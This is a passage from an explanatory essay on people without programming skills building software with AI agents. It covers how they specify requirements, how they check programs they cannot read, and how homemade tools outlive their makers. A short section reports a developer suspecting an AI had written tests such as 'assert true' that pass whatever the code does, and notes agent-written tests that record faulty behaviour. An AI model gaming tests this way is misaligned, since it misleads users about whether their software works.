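| How long do people have to reply? | 24 hours | That's no use for a slot this afternoon |
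| What happens to the patient's later appointment? | It stays in the diary | The clinic should offer it to somebody else |
| Who can open the list? | Anyone with a staff login | Temporary staff shouldn't see why people are coming in |
| What if a text message fails to send? | The app records an error | Somebody has to phone the patient |

An agent can settle some of these by following convention. Every booking website has to handle two people wanting the same place, so an agent has plenty of examples to follow, as it does for login pages and date formats. But it won't find out how this clinic treats urgent referrals from any website.

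The most troublesome decisions are those where a sensible default is wrong. Offering the slot to whoever has waited longest looks fair, and the preview will look fine even if that rule is wrong for the practice. The receptionist may not have the final say on every question. The practice manager probably decides who can see patients' reasons for visiting, so part of the skill is knowing whom to ask.

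*ClarEval* (2026) tests how coding agents handle unclear instructions, using three kinds of gap: a missing goal, missing constraints and vague wording. The receptionist's request has a clear enough goal, and its main gap is missing constraints.

Gaps of this kind matter more in new software. According to *ICAE-Bench* (2026), another test of coding agents, a missing detail usually affects only one part of an existing program but can affect the whole structure of a new one. For example, an agent might design a database on the assumption that each patient is waiting for only one appointment. If a patient turns out to be waiting for both a doctor and a physiotherapist, the agent may have to redesign the database.

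### Missing facts and wrong words

Students and teachers often blame failed requests on a lack of technical vocabulary. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this against another explanation, that beginners don't know what information a model needs. The study used 1,749 prompts that 80 students at three institutions had written in early 2023. Each student had completed exactly one programming course.

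Each student tried eight small problems. For each one, they saw a few inputs with the correct outputs and described in words what the program should do. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 then generated code from the description alone. If the code failed, the student could revise the description or give up.

One problem asked for the total of a grocery bill with tax. For six eggs at 0.99, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves at 3.50, with 7% tax, the sum is

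$$(6 \times 0.99 + 1.49 + 2 \times 3.50) \times 1.07 = 15.4401$$

One student described the arithmetic correctly but didn't mention rounding, so the program failed to produce the correct output, 15.44. It passed once the student added a sentence about rounding to two decimal places.

Experienced teachers listed the facts that each problem required. A student's last prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it contained all of them and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Many students kept rewording their prompts and getting the same wrong results. These students solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the others.

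To test the effect of vocabulary, Lucchetti and colleagues replaced technical terms in prompts with words that students commonly use, and vice versa, then ran the prompts on two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Correcting students' terms did not reliably improve the results. Some wrong words made the results worse, such as "print" instead of "return", because the two words refer to different operations in programming.

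The vocabulary result is the stronger of the two because it comes from an experiment. The teachers drew up their lists partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, which explains some of the gap between 86% and 40%. Careful students may also have been better at the problems in other ways, and a current agent would probably round a grocery bill without being told to.

People who don't program also have trouble working out why a request failed. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied people without AI expertise writing instructions for a chatbot that ran on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. According to Thorgeirsson and colleagues, such people tend to try out prompts "opportunistically, not systematically" and bring misleading assumptions from everyday conversation. For instance, they might expect the chatbot to ask what a vague instruction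 means, as a colleague often would, but the models of that time usually carried on without asking.

Models have changed a great deal since then, but people's habits may have changed less. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of people who vibe code, non-developers were less likely than novice or professional programmers to say they gave the AI rich context, and more likely to say they let it take the lead. Nobody checked these self-reports against the respondents' actual prompts.

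### The Zurich experiment

The best evidence on which skills matter comes from an experiment by Thorgeirsson and colleagues at ETH Zurich. They registered their questions and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They recruited 100 students from two universities in Zurich. About half studied engineering or technology. All had taken an introductory computer science course and used a language model for programming.

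The students took three tests. The first had 12 computer science questions, written in a made-up notation that favoured no programming language. The second had 16 reasoning puzzles. In the third, they had 20 minutes to explain a technical concept to an educated reader outside their field, and independent graders marked the explanations.

The students also built or extended three small web applications. The researchers developed two realistic tasks, including a meal planner, from ideas that eight experts had proposed and rated. They designed the third themselves and gave it deliberately uninformative labels so that the AI couldn't guess its purpose. The students received no written specification, since they could have pasted one into the chat. Instead, they explored a working sample and described it to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. They could see the resulting application but never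 its code. A grader scored each feature without knowing whose work it was, and the average score was 45%.

| Skill | Correlation with performance | After controlling for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| General reasoning | 0.35 | – |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19 (not statistically significant) |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.39 means that the student who knew more computer science built the better applications in about 63% of random pairs. For writing, the figure is 59%. Computer science and writing together accounted for only 21% of the variation in performance.

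The last column of the table allows for the possibility that clever students do well at everything. If $r_{sp}$ is the correlation between a skill and performance, $r_{sg}$ between the skill and general reasoning, and $r_{gp}$ between reasoning and performance, the adjusted correlation is

$$\frac{r_{sp} - r_{sg}\,r_{gp}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sg}^2)(1-r_{gp}^2)}}$$

For computer science, this is $(0.386 - 0.417 \times 0.352)/0.851$, or 0.28. The reasoning test was short and not very reliable, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the effect of reasoning.

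Writing may matter as well as computer science, even though only computer science remained significant. The confidence interval for writing runs from −0.01 to 0.39, which includes the adjusted figure for computer science. In a model that contained both skills but not reasoning, each predicted performance independently.

Students couldn't see the code, so those who knew computer science couldn't use that knowledge to read or fix it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that these students may be better at breaking a problem into parts, or may know more useful vocabulary. Lucchetti's results make the vocabulary explanation less likely. Someone who has learned how programs store data might think to say what should happen to already chosen meals when the user lowers the budget.

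Writing skill probably helped students by improving their prompts. An expert graded the prompts for coherence, clarity and suitable complexity, without seeing the applications. The grades correlated with performance at 0.48, more strongly than any of the three tests did. In a statistical model, prompt quality accounted for about half of the link between writing and performance. However, the expert graded each student's whole series of prompts, so students whose applications were going badly may have received lower grades because their prompts were full of complaints about things that still didn't work.

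Students who said they used language models more often tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.26). Heavy use might weaken people's writing, or weaker writers might turn to AI more. Either way, frequent use alone didn't seem to teach people to specify programs well.

The experiment provides little evidence about complete beginners, since everybody had taken a programming course. It might understate the value of computer science, because comparing people who have some training with people who have none could show a bigger difference. The time limits were also strict, and several students ran out of time when they were close to a solution.

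The design also left out much of what makes specification hard. The sample application showed the students what to build, and the platform flagged any features they missed. They didn't have to work out requirements for themselves, such as the rule that urgent referrals go first. So the experiment measured how well people describe a program they can already see, which is only part of the receptionist's job.

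### A one-day hackathon

At a hackathon, students do have to decide what to build. *Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) describes one at a Brazilian public university, where 31 undergraduates in nine teams had about nine hours to turn an idea into a prototype. The students chose their own tools, including Lovable, v0, ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, so the results aren't specific to any one model.

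Of the 27 students who completed a survey, 19 said their application was mostly or completely functional, though only three thought it had no bugs. The students learned the names of interface elements, such as "card" and "footer", as they worked. Some tools allowed only a few free requests, which usefully led one team to plan its prompts. The team had ten credits, so it tried to include as much as possible in each prompt. It also had ChatGPT improve every prompt before giving it to an app builder.

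Domain knowledge mattered too. A team building a map of safe places for LGBTQ+ people said ChatGPT missed the social side of the problem. Design students paid attention to how people would use the application, and others raised accessibility. But teams settled on ideas quickly, and about 40% of respondents agreed they had generated and reworked only one idea. A polished first version may make people stop asking what else the software could do.

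Gama and colleagues write that non-programmers sometimes delivered results comparable to those of programmers. The evidence for this is thin, because only four of the survey's respondents came from outside computing, and such participants usually worked in teams with computing students. The event does show that newcomers can enjoy this kind of work, and a literature student went on to build a website by herself.

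### Agents that ask questions

An agent can make up for some of a user's inexperience by asking for missing information. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite real reports of problems in open-source software, leaving out some of the information. A coding agent solved 43.8% of the problems with the full reports and 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

They then let an AI ask questions before the agent began, with GPT-5 playing the user and answering from the full report. Given 500 incomplete reports, the agent solved about 37% of the problems, whether the questions came from GPT-5 or from a small model trained to ask them. The small model asked three questions on average and GPT-5 asked five. Asking more questions often didn't help, and sometimes made the results worse by adding irrelevant information.

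The useful questions were those a user could answer, generally about things they could see, such as the URL in an error message, rather than the internal state of a program's cache. For the waiting list, an agent should ask whether an urgent patient goes ahead of somebody who has waited longer, but it should work out by itself how to stop two people from booking the same slot.

Newer agents still struggle with larger jobs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 100 tasks based on real software projects from the freelance website Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent first questions an AI that plays the client, then has to build the software without further help. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed every test on 67 tasks, and the weakest did so on 39.

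The agents also answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%, so even after an interview it had missed or misunderstood some requirements. Models that understood the requirements better also built better software, with a correlation of 0.89. The comparison covered only nine models, and the correlation may mean that strong models are good at both.

Both experiments probably overstate how useful questions would be with real people, because the simulated users are given the complete requirements. The receptionist may never have considered whether a patient who ignores two offers should stay on the list. But a question could also prompt her to think of a new requirement, and experiments with simulated users can't show that benefit.

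### Examples as specifications

People often find it easier to decide a case than to state a rule. The receptionist could write:

- A 10-minute slot opens up. Mr Ahmed has a routine problem, has waited since March and needs 10 minutes. Mrs Lee is urgent, joined the list on Monday and needs 30. Offer it to Mr Ahmed.
- The same people are waiting, but the slot is 30 minutes. Offer it to Mrs Lee.

The first example shows that the appointment has to fit, even if somebody else is more urgent. The second shows that urgency matters more than waiting time. If the right answer depends on five yes-or-no facts, there are $2^5 = 32$ combinations. She can't give an example of every one, so she should choose cases in which two considerations conflict.

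Examples alone can also mislead a model, as Flash Fill's mistakes with names showed. In Lucchetti's data, a few students passed the tests by writing the expected answers into the prompt, which produced a program that worked only for those inputs. Explaining the reason for each example makes such errors less likely, and the receptionist can later use the same examples to test the result.

Some evidence suggests that giving examples helps. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people with and without programming experience described how to turn inputs into outputs. How they communicated, such as whether they used plenty of examples, mattered more than their programming expertise, which gave only a modest advantage. This is encouraging because people can learn to give examples much faster than they can learn to program.

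### Restating the code in plain steps

An AI tool can also show people how it interpreted their request. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) presents an Excel add-in that did this with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The user typed a request, Codex wrote a short program, and the add-in translated the program back into numbered steps that the user could edit.

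One participant wanted to know how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won. The add-in's steps were roughly:

1. Select rows where column "Host City" is New Orleans
2. Select column "Winner"
3. Count

The program was counting all games played in the city, regardless of who won. The number alone would have looked plausible, but the mistake was visible in the first step. The participant changed that step to select rows in which the winner was the New Orleans Saints.

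The add-in created the steps from the code by fixed rules, so they described what the program did. A chatbot's explanation of its own code might instead describe what the code was meant to do. Similarly, the finished code may differ from the plans that app builders show before they start.

Liu and colleagues compared the add-in with a version that gave general advice on wording requests and let people break them into steps themselves. All 24 participants solved all three tasks, whichever version they used. Those with the restated steps took slightly longer (33 minutes against 28) and made more attempts on average, but neither difference was statistically significant. They seemed better at noticing when an answer was partly right, building on such answers 19 times, against 7 in the other group. Several said the steps made it easier to check and trust the result.

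Judging by what participants said and did, the method improved their understanding but didn't make them faster. Many already knew formulas or programming, and the programs were only a few lines long. The waiting-list app might need thousands of lines, and nobody would read that many steps. An agent could restate only the rules that affect patients, but it would first have to choose the right ones.

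The participants' own language also changed. One typed "rows where basement not zero" and remarked that it wouldn't make sense spoken aloud. Dijkstra would have recognised this as a move towards formal notation, which the participant made within minutes and without a programming course.

### Does knowing how to program matter?

The Zurich experiment seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that people outside software succeed with Claude Code almost as often as people who work in software (29% of sessions versus 34%). The wider literature doesn't resolve this. Siddeeq and colleagues found many sources about novices and many about experts, but their review recorded which group each source addressed without comparing the two groups' results.

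The two results can be compared with a rough calculation. In Zurich, a student who scored one standard deviation higher in computer science performed 0.39 standard deviations better on average. If performance follows a bell curve and success means passing a fixed threshold, it takes an improvement of about 0.14 standard deviations to raise the success rate from 29% to 34%. That corresponds to a difference in computer science knowledge of

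$$\frac{0.14}{0.39} \approx 0.36 \text{ standard deviations}$$

The two findings would therefore be consistent if software workers who use Claude Code knew only slightly more computer science than its other users. The gap is surely larger than that, even though many of those other users can program, so something else must be offsetting it.

Domain expertise is the most likely candidate. It couldn't help the Zurich students, because they were all describing a sample application they had just seen for the first time. At work, an accountant who asks for a reconciliation script knows which entries should match. People at work can also choose tasks they expect to manage, while the Zurich students all had to attempt the same ones. The two findings could both be right if knowledge of computing helps people describe a given program and knowledge of the problem helps them decide what the program should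 do.

This is still a guess, because neither study measured both kinds of knowledge separately. A better study would recruit four groups: clinic receptionists who can program, receptionists who can't, and people from other jobs with and without programming skills. Researchers would test everyone's skills, then give each person a current AI agent and the same vague request for a waiting-list app. Other experienced receptionists would judge the apps against a hidden list of cases, such as the urgent patient who needs 30 minutes. Participants would then repeat the exercise with a task from outside clinics, to see whether any advantage the receptionists had disappeared.

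Even that would show only which people do well, not what to teach the others. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained people to state requirements and tested them before and after. A similar trial could randomly assign complete beginners to a few hours of practice in finding missing cases, the same number of hours of programming lessons, or no training.

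## How can people check a program they cannot read?

Even a careful request can produce a faulty program, so whoever made the request has to check whether the program works. Someone who can't read code mostly has to do this by running the program and watching what it does.

### What running a program can show

Some faults are obvious. If the receptionist's waiting-list app puts its "Offer slot" button on top of a patient's name, she will notice and ask the agent to move it. She could easily miss that the app has stopped putting urgent referrals first, because the list would otherwise look normal. She also cannot tell from her own screen whether a stranger could open the list.

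*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) describes "silent behavioral failures", in which an application runs and looks normal but doesn't do what its user wanted. In the paper's example, a customer enters a valid discount code in a shopping app, clicks "Apply" and sees the message "Discount applied!" The code calculates the lower total but neither displays nor saves it. Someone who reads only the message will think the feature works.

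Vir and colleagues tested how common such failures are by having Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the app builder Lovable each build four applications in four stages. They compared every version with expectations they had written beforehand and found 23 distinct failures. Some appeared only when the user reloaded the page. For instance, the image galleries stored favourites by position, so different pictures could be marked as favourites after a reload.

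Other failures appeared only after a change. All three systems built a scheduler in which a speaker could occupy only one slot. When a later prompt allowed several speakers in the same slot, all three dropped the earlier rule. A user who had checked the rule at the start would have had no reason to check it again. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. DAPLab's *why vibe coding fails and how to fix it* (2026), from the same Columbia University laboratory, analysed five coding agents and found that the most serious and common problems involved error handling and business logic, and were often silent.

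### A fault at a boundary

A program can also give correct answers for months and then a wrong one. Suppose a bookkeeper asks for a payroll tool. In an invented tax system, people pay nothing on their first $10,000 of income, 20% on the next $40,000 and 40% on anything above $50,000. The tax on an income of $x$ dollars is

$$T(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \le 10{,}000 \\ 0.2\,(x - 10{,}000) & \text{if } 10{,}000 < x \le 50{,}000 \\ 8{,}000 + 0.4\,(x - 50{,}000) & \text{if } x > 50{,}000 \end{cases}$$

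The program gets the last line wrong. Once somebody earns more than $50,000, it charges 40% on everything above $10,000.

| Income | Correct tax | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $30,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $50,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| $50,001 | $8,000.40 | $16,000.40 |
| $90,000 | $24,000 | $32,000 |

If one employee in 50 earns more than $50,000 and the bookkeeper checks 20 payslips at random, she has about a 67% chance ($0.98^{20}$) of missing the fault. Two tests, one just below the threshold and one just above it, would find it. She wouldn't need to know the correct tax, because one more dollar of income shouldn't add $8,000 to anyone's tax.

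Some boundary faults affect only a single value. If a shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more and the program requires more than $50, only an order of exactly $50 reveals the mistake. As Dijkstra remarked, testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none.

### How people check now

*From Prompting to Verification* asked 162 people who vibe code how they deal with the results. A third were non-developers, a third novices and a third professionals. The groups had similar opinions of the AI's code, and all tended to agree that it sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly.

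The groups differed more in what they did next. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, their agreement that people sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the AI's code. The median was 4 for non-developers, 3 for novices and 2 for professionals. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to prompt again instead of debugging by hand. About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never check it were non-developers.

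The survey concludes that vibe coding is "partially democratising", because it lets more people create software without making them equally able to evaluate it. That seems right, but the differences were modest. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they ran code without checking it, tested it carefully or asked the AI to find its own mistakes. The answers are also self-reported, and a professional may count reading the code as "checking" while somebody else counts clicking a few buttons. Over half of the non-developers said they did at least some coding without AI, so the gap could be wider for people who can't read code at all.

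Practice with AI may not by itself lead people to check its code more often. In a further analysis, people who did more coding without AI checked the AI's code more often. Those who had been vibe coding for longer re-prompted the AI less often, but they didn't check its code more often.

An earlier review by the same researchers, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), gives a bleaker picture. It covers 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blogs, articles and other practitioner sources. Many people skipped testing, used the code as it came or asked the AI to check it. However, the review can't show how common this is, because the researchers looked for accounts of minimal checking and excluded experienced developers who had reviewed the code carefully. Siddeeq and colleagues, who used a looser definition of vibe coding, found more checking in their sources than the original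 idea of vibe coding would suggest.

### Thirty-one error messages

Once a fault is visible, somebody still has to get it fixed. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025), 19 students used 61% of their prompts to debug code the AI had written.

*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 online videos about vibe coding, seven of which showed people at work. In one of these, a streamer with no formal training in programming worked on a web application for nearly five hours without opening a file. Over about an hour, the streamer sent Claude Code 31 consecutive prompts containing only error messages. The streamer envied senior developers, who would know what "kwargs" meant (a Python term for inputs that a programmer passes by name).

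Pasting in an error message is often sensible. The experienced programmers in Sarkar and Drosos's *Vibe Coding* did it too, sometimes adding only "Please fix it". But they could also inspect the browser's error log, guess the cause and test their guess. A professional in one of Chou's videos read the code and fixed it himself when the AI kept failing. The person with the 31 messages could do none of this, and could only hope that the next attempt would work.

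Seven recordings are too few to show how common this is, and people who stream to an audience may exaggerate. Agents now usually read error messages themselves, so an hour like that one is probably rarer, but silent failures produce no error message.

### What professionals do differently

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 more. Nine of the 13 were working on familiar kinds of task and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Two people had plans with about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once.

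Another three were working outside their expertise, which makes them more relevant to non-programmers. They watched what the agent decided to do and tested the program through its interface, without necessarily reading the code. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and the third used a debugger to track down a fault. They were still drawing on technical knowledge that the receptionist doesn't have.

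These observations date from the second half of 2025, and some professionals seem to have relaxed since then. Willison, for example, admits that he no longer reads every line. Working in small steps is still useful, and people can do it without reading code. If the receptionist asks for one change at a time and tries the app after each, she will know which change broke it. But she needs some sense of what counts as a small change. In the five-hour session, a single prompt included requests for everything from a different database to a new design, and the agent took 27 minutes to respond.

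### Checks that don't require reading code

The simplest method is to try inputs whose right answers are already known. It helps to write the answers down first, as Vir and colleagues did with their expectations, because people who see a plausible result can easily believe it's what they expected. Vir and colleagues describe many failures that an ordinary user could see, such as a thumbnail that opens the wrong picture. The Bucharest teacher who built the school-trips app could also have found most of its faults just by using it, although she and her co-author needed more than 24 hours of testing.

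Examples from the original request can serve as tests too. The receptionist has already decided that a 10-minute slot goes to Mr Ahmed and a 30-minute slot to Mrs Lee. She can ask the agent to turn these cases into automatic tests and run them after every change. The tests would catch the kind of dropped rule that Vir and colleagues found in the scheduler. One professional in Chou's videos recommends writing the test cases by hand and then letting the AI generate code until they pass. But if no case involves a patient who is waiting for two different appointments, the tests can miss mistakes that affect such patients.

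There is little direct evidence on how well non-programmers check programs they cannot read. In *From Prompting to Verification*, all three groups were about equally likely to say that they define tests or checks before or while they prompt, but respondents weren't asked to show them.

When a new program replaces an old one, people can give both the same inputs and investigate any differences. If the bookkeeper runs last year's payroll through her new tool, an extra $8,000 of tax on the director's salary will stand out.

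The rebuilding of old video games shows how useful such a comparison can be. In "matching decompilation", hobbyists write source code that should compile to exactly the same machine code as the original game. A computer can compare the two automatically, so an AI agent can keep trying and check after each attempt how close it is. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that this work used to take several contributors years for a moderately sized game. In October 2026 decomp.dev, a website for such projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community by making the work so easy.

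The site's administrator still thought that good results required guidance and code review, and complained about people who rushed out "half-baked, barely-functional" versions of games for other machines. Those versions can't be tested by exact match, because they have to differ from the original. Most homemade software has the same problem. The receptionist's old system is a paper list and her own judgement, so to test the app she would have to assign each slot herself for a few weeks and see where its choices differ from hers. An old system may also contain mistakes, which an exact copy would preserve.

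People can check a program's result by working it out again from the original data, without looking at how the program does it, so that they don't copy its mistakes. Herndon, Ash and Pollin did this with Reinhart and Rogoff's growth figures and knew something was wrong before they saw the spreadsheet. The bookkeeper could work out a few payslips by hand or with the tax authority's calculator. Asking the agent that wrote the program to redo the sums is less useful, because it may get the tax bands wrong in the same way.

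### Tools that show what is still untested

People who use these methods still have to know when they have tested enough. The computer scientists Margaret Burnett and Gregg Rothermel worked with colleagues on a way to show this in spreadsheets, called "What You See Is What You Test". A cell with an untested formula has a red border. When users tick a value they know is right, the borders of that cell and the cells that feed into it change from red towards blue.

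If a formula contains an "if", a tick covers only the part of the formula that produced the value on the screen. In a spreadsheet version of the payroll tool, the tax cell would stay purple, meaning partly tested, until the bookkeeper tried an income above $50,000. In an experiment that Rothermel, Burnett and colleagues published in 2000, people who could see the colours did more thorough testing than people who couldn't, and showed less of the overconfidence that is common among spreadsheet makers. But the colours can't help somebody who ticks a wrong value.

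FlowCheck, the tool that Vir and colleagues developed, lets people state what they expect of a web application by clicking on its parts. For the discount code, the expectation might be

$$P(\text{the total changes} \mid \text{the user clicks "Apply" with a valid code}) = 1$$

which means that the total must change every time. A probability of 0 would mean that it must never change. The tool doesn't run the application. It traces every path through the code that starts with the click, and checks whether the discounted amount reaches the total on the screen. The user sees only whether the expectation holds.

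FlowCheck found all 30 faults that Vir and colleagues planted in four applications and raised no false alarms, but each fault broke an expectation that somebody had already stated. The receptionist would still have to think of the expectation that matters. The tool's language could fully express only 11 of the 23 failures that arose naturally in the team's earlier study. FlowCheck also can't check anything that depends on running the program, such as what an outside service sends back.

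### Tests that the agent writes itself

App builders already run automatic tests that catch many mistakes. But when the tests pass, users should still ask where the expected answers came from.

A tool that generates tests often bases them on the existing code. Vir and colleagues point out that such tests can record what the code does instead of what it should do. If the agent reads its faulty payroll program and writes a test for an income of $60,000, the test may require a tax of $20,000. The program then passes, although the correct tax is $12,000.

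A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the program gets the top tax band wrong, and that a correct program always passes. If the bookkeeper takes the expected answers from the tax authority, her tests might catch a wrong program nine times out of ten. After a pass, the chance that the program is wrong falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2\%$$

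If the agent takes the answers from its own code, its tests might catch a wrong program only one time in ten. A pass then leaves the chance at

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8} \approx 18\%$$

which is hardly better than not testing at all.

An agent may also write a test that checks nothing, and a user who never sees the code has little chance of noticing. A professional in one of Chou and colleagues' videos asked for tests that "properly" pass, because he didn't want the AI to write `assert true`, a test that succeeds whatever the program does. When the AI reported that everything had passed, he suspected that it had written the tests to pass. He looked at the values inside the running program, then thought up more unusual cases with the AI and found a bug. Agents are good at listing cases that people might forget. Non-programmers can use them this way too, as long as someone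 who knows the work decides what the right answers are.

A second AI can also review the first one's work. When Vir and colleagues asked three models to find the 30 planted faults, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.7, found 26. That is a lot of help for someone who can't read code, and newer models would probably find more. But a reviewer that has only the code and the original request will probably miss a rule the request left out, such as the one about shared rooms in the double-booking tool.

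### Proofs

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. In formal verification, somebody states a property in mathematical language, and a computer checks a step-by-step proof that the program always has it. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of ready-made code) and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic did this work with a company called Theorem.

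Users don't have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because the computer rejects any step that doesn't follow. In that respect, a proof is much stronger evidence than a test written by the same agent, but it establishes only the property that somebody chose to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs show that certain test programs built from the libraries exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, for inputs under 64 megabytes and on a mathematical model of one kind of computer.

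The faulty payroll program never crashes, so a proof that it doesn't crash would be valid but wouldn't help the bookkeeper. To rule out her problem, somebody would have to prove that the program's answer equals the correct tax $T(x)$ for every income $x$, which requires writing the formula for $T(x)$ correctly. If the agent writes the formula and makes the same mistake in it, the computer will verify a program that charges the wrong tax.

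She could start with something simpler, which she can state without any mathematics: nobody should take home less money because they earn more. If $P(x)$ is the tax that the program charges, then for any two incomes $x < y$,

$$x - P(x) \le y - P(y)$$

An agent could translate her sentence into this form and then look for a proof or a counterexample. Here it would find a counterexample at the threshold, where take-home pay drops from $42,000 to $34,000.60 when income rises by a dollar. But the property would hold for a program that left out the top band and charged 20% on everything above $10,000, so she would still need to check a high earner's payslip against an answer she trusts.

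## What happens when others come to depend on a homemade program?

Even if the bookkeeper's payroll tool passes every check she can think of, it will need changing when the government raises the $50,000 threshold to $52,000. By then a second branch may have copied the tool, and the pensions officer may be taking monthly totals from it. If the bookkeeper updates only her own version, two people who both earn $60,000 will pay different amounts of tax. If she has left, the company may not know who can change the tool, or whose credit card pays for the app builder.

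Companies can come to rely on a homemade program without anyone deciding that they should, because each copy saves somebody some work. Spreadsheets accumulate in much the same way. Shubbak and Thorne (2016), in *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets*, write that people would often rather make a new spreadsheet than search for an old one, which leaves organisations with overlapping files that can contradict each other. Coster, Leon and colleagues (2011), in *Controls over Spreadsheets for Financial Reporting in Practice*, surveyed 38 US public companies. Of the 31 that answered a question about versions, 19 had no documented procedure for limiting people to the latest version.

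### Naur's theory of programs

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur tried to explain why programs are hard to take over. He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a "theory", in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has the theory can explain which part of the world each piece of code deals with, justify why it is written as it is, and see how best to change it when the world changes.

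One of his examples is a compiler that worked very well. The programmers who wrote it gave a second group, which wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. The second group still proposed patches several times that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, although the documents discussed at length the features they could have used instead. The first group spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but many additions had made it useless.

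Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may go on producing useful results, and people notice its death only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. He calls it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from the code and documents alone. He says a new team should usually throw the code away and solve the problem afresh, which he expects to cost no more.

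His evidence, two cases from his own experience and that of people he knew, is too weak to support "strictly impossible." The second group's documents weren't enough, but better documents or more time might have been. Barn and Clark object that it must be possible to state a theory separately from its program, since otherwise people can test the theory only after building the program, which is too late. That is a good reason to want written theories, but it doesn't show that people can write down everything a programmer knows.

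### When nobody ever understood the code

The bookkeeper has part of a theory of her program. She knows why each payroll rule exists, but she can't say which code applies it. The agent could, but in a new session it may have only the files and any conversation the app builder saved. By Naur's definition, her program was never alive, even if it runs well. Some spreadsheet makers are not much better off. *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (Rittweger and Langan, 2010) cites a study in which ten spreadsheet developers struggled to explain parts of spreadsheets they had built themselves.

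Naur thought that working out a theory from somebody else's code was difficult, frustrating and slow. An agent can read the whole payroll tool in minutes, describe what each part does and find every place that uses the $50,000 threshold. Rereading the code is probably enough for a change like the new threshold.

An agent is less help with the reasons behind the code. Suppose the tool leaves one employee's overtime out of his pension contributions. An agent can find that rule quickly, but the code may not show whether the rule comes from his contract, an agreement that has since expired, or a mistake. If the new bookkeeper asks the agent to simplify the pension rules, it has to guess whether to keep the exception, unless her predecessor gave the reason in her original request and the company kept the conversation. In that respect, software made by prompting could be easier to hand over than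 Naur's compiler, because the maker has to put at least some of her intentions into words.

Agents have also made Naur's advice to start afresh much easier to follow. The new bookkeeper could describe the payroll rules as she understands them and have another tool the same day. The new tool would lack the overtime exception if nobody remembered it. She could find the difference by running last year's payroll through both tools, but she would still have to find somebody who knew the reason for the exception.

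### The missing COVID-19 cases

A program that nobody has changed can also fail because it has more data to handle than before. This happened in autumn 2020 at Public Health England (PHE), the agency that collected England's COVID-19 test results. According to the BBC's *Excel*, commercial laboratories sent PHE their results as plain text files. An automatic process copied these into Excel templates for uploading to a central system, which passed the results to contact tracers.

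Public Health England's developers had chosen XLS, a file format from 1987 that holds about 65,000 rows. Each test result took up several rows, so a template had room for only about 1,400 cases. Once a template was full, the process left out any further cases. The government later denied that the old format was the cause, though it agreed that some files had exceeded a size limit.

Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) puts the number of missing cases from 25 September to 2 October at 15,841, nearly a quarter of England's cases in those eight days. People who tested positive received their results as normal, but contact tracers didn't get the missing cases until PHE found the problem and transferred them, which it had done by 1 a.m. on 3 October.

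The newer XLSX format holds 16 times as many rows, so it would have raised the limit to about 22,000 cases per template, but that would only have postponed the problem if cases kept rising. Comparing the number of cases going in with the number coming out would have revealed the loss on the first day. The health secretary told Parliament that the decision to replace the system had been made two months earlier. PHE had its own developers, so this wasn't a case of non-programmers going wrong, but it does show how long people can rely on a makeshift system before they meet its limits.

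Researchers disagree about how much harm the delay did. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, compared areas with more and fewer missing cases and linked the error to over 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 deaths. That is about eight extra infections for each missing case, so the total would have to include people infected several steps down the chain of transmission.

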